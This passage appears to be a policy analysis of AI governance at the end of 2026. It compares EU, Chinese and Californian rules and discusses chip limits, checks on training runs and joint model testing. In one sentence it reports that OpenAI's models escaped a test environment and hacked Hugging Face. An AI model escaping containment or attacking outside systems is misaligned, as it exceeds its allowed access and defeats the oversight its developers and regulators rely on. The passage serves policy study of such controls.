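The number of new projects should also be compared with a baseline. The CNAS index grew by an average of four to five projects a month between January 2023 and mid-2026. At that rate, it would add about 25 more in the second half of 2026 even if the June order had no effect. The recent rate was probably above the average, so the baseline should be higher.

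| Step | Sign of a strong loop | Sign of a weak loop |
|---|---|---|
| From restriction to concern | Customers keep a second supplier after access returns | Customers drop their backup plans |
| From concern to money | Governments fund new projects and cite lost access | Governments relabel old plans or set targets without funding them |
| From money to capability | Projects train models from scratch and stay within months of the frontier | Projects adapt foreign models on foreign chips |
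| From capability to loss of control | New developers release what others restrict | New developers adopt similar limits |

The evidence so far is strongest for the first step, at least among politicians, and weakest for the second. The third has happened in China, but China had money, engineers and a chip programme before the controls, so it is a poor guide to what a smaller country could do after losing access.

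DeepSeek's V5 could be a clearer test. If DeepSeek trains the model mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and stays within a few months of the best American models, it will show that a country can replace a restricted technology well enough to compete. If DeepSeek returns to NVIDIA chips for training once it can buy enough of them, Chinese demand for Ascend probably depends on the restrictions, and easing them could slow the growth of a separate supply chain.

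## How separate developers can be held to common safety rules

Each new developer makes a common safety rule harder to agree on and enforce. Three parties have three pairs of positions to reconcile, and ten have 45. A single treaty text avoids most of those separate negotiations, but every party still has to accept it. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 73 per cent with three parties and 35 per cent with ten.

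Larger groups also tend to settle for weaker rules. Suppose three governments would accept at most eight, six and five weeks of safety testing before a release. The longest period they could all accept is five weeks. If a fourth government joins and would accept only one week, a rule that needs everyone's consent can require at most one week.

Governments disagree about how to regulate AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 62 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. It found that the EU emphasised human rights, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, among others, preferred light regulation to attract business. These positions can change. Both countries endorsed a call for stronger international oversight in September 2026.

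A developer can also gain by staying outside an agreement. Suppose all developers are the same size, and each one that accepts a strict rule loses 5 per cent of its customers to a single outsider. The outsider's business grows by 10 per cent if two developers join and by 45 per cent if nine do. Staying out therefore becomes more tempting as more developers join, unless outsiders also lose something, such as access to a large market.

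The tools that depend least on the number of developers work through something that many developers share, such as chip suppliers or customers.

### Promises and responsibility

Developers have so far agreed to common rules mainly by making promises. In September 2026, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Canadian developer Cohere and Canada's government also joined (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

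A large survey of experts gives some reasons to doubt that promises are enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer several times and see one another's answers between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about.

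For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion within five years. They did this once for a future with no new AI safeguards and once for a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. On average, they gave competition between developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards and a 7 per cent chance with them.

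The drop is encouraging. The figure for dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5 per cent, and fell only to 12 per cent, so the experts seem to think that competitive pressure is relatively easy to reduce. But the study did not define the safeguards or ask which ones would work, and different experts may have imagined very different policies.

The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power or data scored comparatively low, although computing power is one of the easiest places to apply controls. The question combined who should act, who can act and who causes the harm, so a low score doesn't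 mean controls on suppliers would fail.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer bears all the losses from slowing down, while society gets most of the benefit. This also gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. The two groups the experts held most responsible could therefore both become less careful, instead of making up for each other's failures.

The percentages are weak forecasts. Specialists in a risk often give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79 per cent of the participants were from Europe or North America, so the study is also a poor guide to what governments elsewhere would accept.

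### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere and only offers a download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must assess risks, test the model against attacks and protect it from theft.

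The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the company doesn't have to deal with a different regulator in each member state.

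California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It relies on developers to publish and follow their safety plans, and does not prescribe particular tests. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops without offering them to the public there. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an official filing. Much of the testing concerns a model's output, including on politics.

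| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models available in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Testing and publication | Summary of training data for all models; risk assessment and adversarial tests above the threshold | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion; labels on AI content | Report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
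| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Usually 1 to 4 hours for significant network-security incidents, under general rules | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Correction orders, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation |

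The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

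Different deadlines are inconvenient but compatible, because a developer can follow the shortest. The difference in penalties matters more. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. In California, the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic spent on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Gaps and conflicts

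Efficient models can fall below the computing-power thresholds in safety laws. A model like DeepSeek V3, which takes about 250 billion operations per token, could train on 40 trillion tokens before reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 16 trillion tokens but would need about 160 trillion to reach California's. Unless it was trained on that many, California's law does not cover it, although government testers found that it could attack small company networks. The European Commission can partly close this gap in the EU by classifying a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

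Modified models are another gap in the rules. In the EU, someone who changes a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties, which is more than it took to train the larger Apertus model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power, so the people most likely to make a model dangerous will rarely count as its providers.

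The EU's rules also cover only some of the activity inside AI labs. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, it was unclear how far the EU AI Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). California's rules are stronger here because they require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards.

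Open-weight developers with no office in a region are the hardest to control. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It exempts many free and open-source models, but not those that pose a systemic risk. A developer such as Moonshot could still ignore a fine if it had no European assets or sales to lose. A withdrawal order might remove the weights from European websites, but it would not affect copies already made.

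Regulators have more influence over the companies that use such models. For example, the German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to Zhang (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The EU can set conditions for Siemens whether or not Alibaba cooperates. Those conditions would protect Siemens' customers, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running Qwen privately.

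Some legal duties could conflict between countries. Zhang warns that Chinese developers that comply more closely with EU rules may run into China's limits on sending frontier model weights abroad. This should matter most for unpublished models, since anyone can already examine published weights. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Mistral, have signed the EU's code on labelling AI content, but no Chinese model developer has.

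American law could cause a similar problem. If the US government again barred foreign nationals from accessing an Anthropic model, as it did in June, and the AI Office asked to test that model, Anthropic could not comply with both.

Even where the rules are clear, regulators have few people to check compliance. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, CeSIA and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including how much computing power they use.

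### Limits on chips

Governments can control AI chips without the agreement of every developer, because so few companies make them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together set conditions for most of the supply. They would not need more governments to join them if the number of developers grew.

Sales records show who is buying enough chips for a large training run. The chips could also help to verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in northern China, but not what the chip is computing.

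Chip limits don't work on chips that are already outside the system. Judging from the Swiss Apertus run, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 chips similar to the H100 for 90 days. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could support about ten such runs at once, if someone could gather and connect them. Chips made in China are also outside the system, and tighter limits give China more reason to make them.

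The governments that control the supply may also use that control for commercial or military advantage. Other countries are more likely to accept limits if American buyers must meet the same safety conditions.

### Checks on large training runs

Governments can learn more by checking what the chips are doing. For example, an agreement might require developers to declare every training run above a certain size. A check could have four steps:

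1. The developer declares its chips and describes the planned run.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with sales records, electricity use and visits to the data centre.
3. During training, the chips record fingerprints of the model's weights at times the developer can't predict.
4. The developer gives inspectors the data and code for a few short stretches of training. They repeat those stretches and check that the results match the fingerprints.

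Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is doing undeclared work and inspectors check k chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre are being used to break the rules, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, even if the data centre has 100,000 chips. The work of inspection therefore grows much more slowly than the number of chips.

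The method needs chips that make records no one can forge, and the cooperation of developers, data-centre owners and their governments. Inspectors would also see valuable secrets, so a rival state would probably want the checks to run on sealed machines that reveal only whether the rules were followed. Even a correct record of a training run doesn't show whether the finished model is safe.

Small training runs are the main weakness of chip limits and training checks. As training costs fall, inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, which would subject many harmless projects to inspection. These measures are therefore most useful for new capabilities and become less useful as those capabilities get cheaper.

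### Joint testing

Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on how much computing power the developer used. Government institutes can also share the work. Ten institutes that each tested the same 30 models would carry out 300 evaluations. If two institutes tested each model and shared the results with the rest, 60 would be enough, and each result could still be checked against another.

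Evaluators can test a closed model only if the developer provides access, ideally before release and with the model's outer filters switched off. They can test published weights without the developer's cooperation. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and that the EU is testing Chinese open-weight models itself. Joint testing is therefore one of the few tools that work on a developer with no local office.

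Testing by a safety institute usually comes too late to stop an open release, although the institute can still warn hospitals and software companies. Testing could prevent a release only if developers submitted their models beforehand and their governments trusted the testers. GIGA notes that China launched its own AI safety institute shortly before the 2025 summit and said it was ready to cooperate. A joint test by Chinese and American institutes would be harder for either country to dismiss as propaganda.

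Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. If testers fail to get a model to write a working exploit, a more skilful user might still succeed, so a model that passes should not have a permanent certificate of safety.

### Shared technical standards

Institutes can share results only if they measure the same thing. When CAISI compared American and Chinese models' refusals, it tested the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models without filters. An institute that tested both without filters might report a smaller gap. A common standard could require results with and without filters, along with the number of attempts and the computing power allowed for each.

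The same applies to incident reports. Under the EU's template, developers report the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence and the response, and later the root cause and any related near misses. If other countries used the same fields, an investigator could see whether models from three developers had failed in the same way. Developers and regulators would have to cooperate, but they would not have to agree on punishments or on how much risk is acceptable.

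Standards don't detect problems by themselves, and a developer can meet a narrow standard without addressing other dangers. They also take time to write, so a standard for testing chatbots may be out of date once most users have agents. But they help new developers, because a small company can copy a proven test instead of inventing its own. Standards are an unusual tool in that they become more valuable as the number of developers grows.

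### Access in exchange for safety

A country with a leading developer could promise other countries reliable access to its models if they accept safety commitments. For instance, a partner might agree to protect model weights, report incidents and stop its own developers from releasing dangerous models openly. The supplier would need one agreement with each partner, rather than one between each pair of partners. The agreements would also give the supplier a right to inspect its partners, and inspections could reveal breaches that an outsider would miss.

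Stanford FSI thinks the offer could appeal even to countries that use open models for most purposes, because they may want the frontier for a few demanding tasks. But good open models reduce what the offer is worth. Suppose frontier access is worth 20 to a country, an open model is worth 14, and the safety commitments cost 5. The country gains 6 from the better model, minus the 5 it pays. If there is a chance p that the supplier will cut it off anyway, the bargain is worthwhile only when

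6(1 − p) > 5

The chance of losing access therefore has to be below 17 per cent. If the open model were worth only 5, the country would accept a chance of up to 67 per cent. The three-week suspension in June made the 17 per cent limit harder to meet.

The partners' priorities are another obstacle. Stanford FSI finds that many poorer countries worry more about job losses in the informal economy than about catastrophes. They might accept safety duties more readily if these came with help on employment or local skills. Stanford FSI also doubts that the US government has the planning and capacity to run such a programme. Charitable foundations have arranged some deals between American laboratories and poorer countries, but these cover specific uses and may not grow into a wider system.

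The bargain is least effective with the most important developers, including China's. China already has laboratories near the frontier, so it would gain less from American access, which Washington is unlikely to offer it.

### One global regime or several smaller ones

The argument for a single regime is that if one careless open release can harm everyone, rules that cover nine out of ten capable developers leave much of the danger in place. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating a new international institution. It would set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability, according to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory, so the signatories'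 support would have brought few frontier developers under common rules.

American opposition is the most immediate obstacle to common rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledges that Washington rejects international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, but the EU is still pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The governments and companies behind the Paris Call take a looser approach. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) holds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

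In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against having one central body to govern AI. They believe AI changes too quickly and governments disagree about too much. They say smaller groups can start sooner, try different methods and copy whatever works, and if one group fails, the others can continue. They point to the internet, which has no central governing body but has run for decades on standards from several organisations. They admit that this system allowed harmful information to spread and left security problems for engineers to fix later.

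In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu see overlapping rules as a likely result of pluralisation, because as power spreads, no leading state can easily make the others follow its rules. They used software to find common topics in national AI policies and found that countries did not divide neatly by region or into followers of one great power. These documents show what governments discuss but not what they enforce, so countries with similar published principles may still differ in whether they inspect developers at all.

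Overlap between safety bodies is most useful when one working safeguard is enough. If the British institute misses a flaw, the Japanese one may find it. Overlap is much less useful when every developer has to hold back, because a company can release its model from the country with the weakest rules. Many groups can therefore produce incident reports, testing methods and advice for hospitals, but a limit on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models has to apply in every country whose developers could build one.

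The United States and China currently oversee almost every frontier developer. Kerry and colleagues argue that any broad limit on military AI has to begin with these two countries, and the same reasoning applies to open release, since only two governments would need to agree. Falling training costs will add other countries, so an agreement would need a way to bring them in early. A government will find it easier to accept a limit before one of its own companies has a valuable model to give up.
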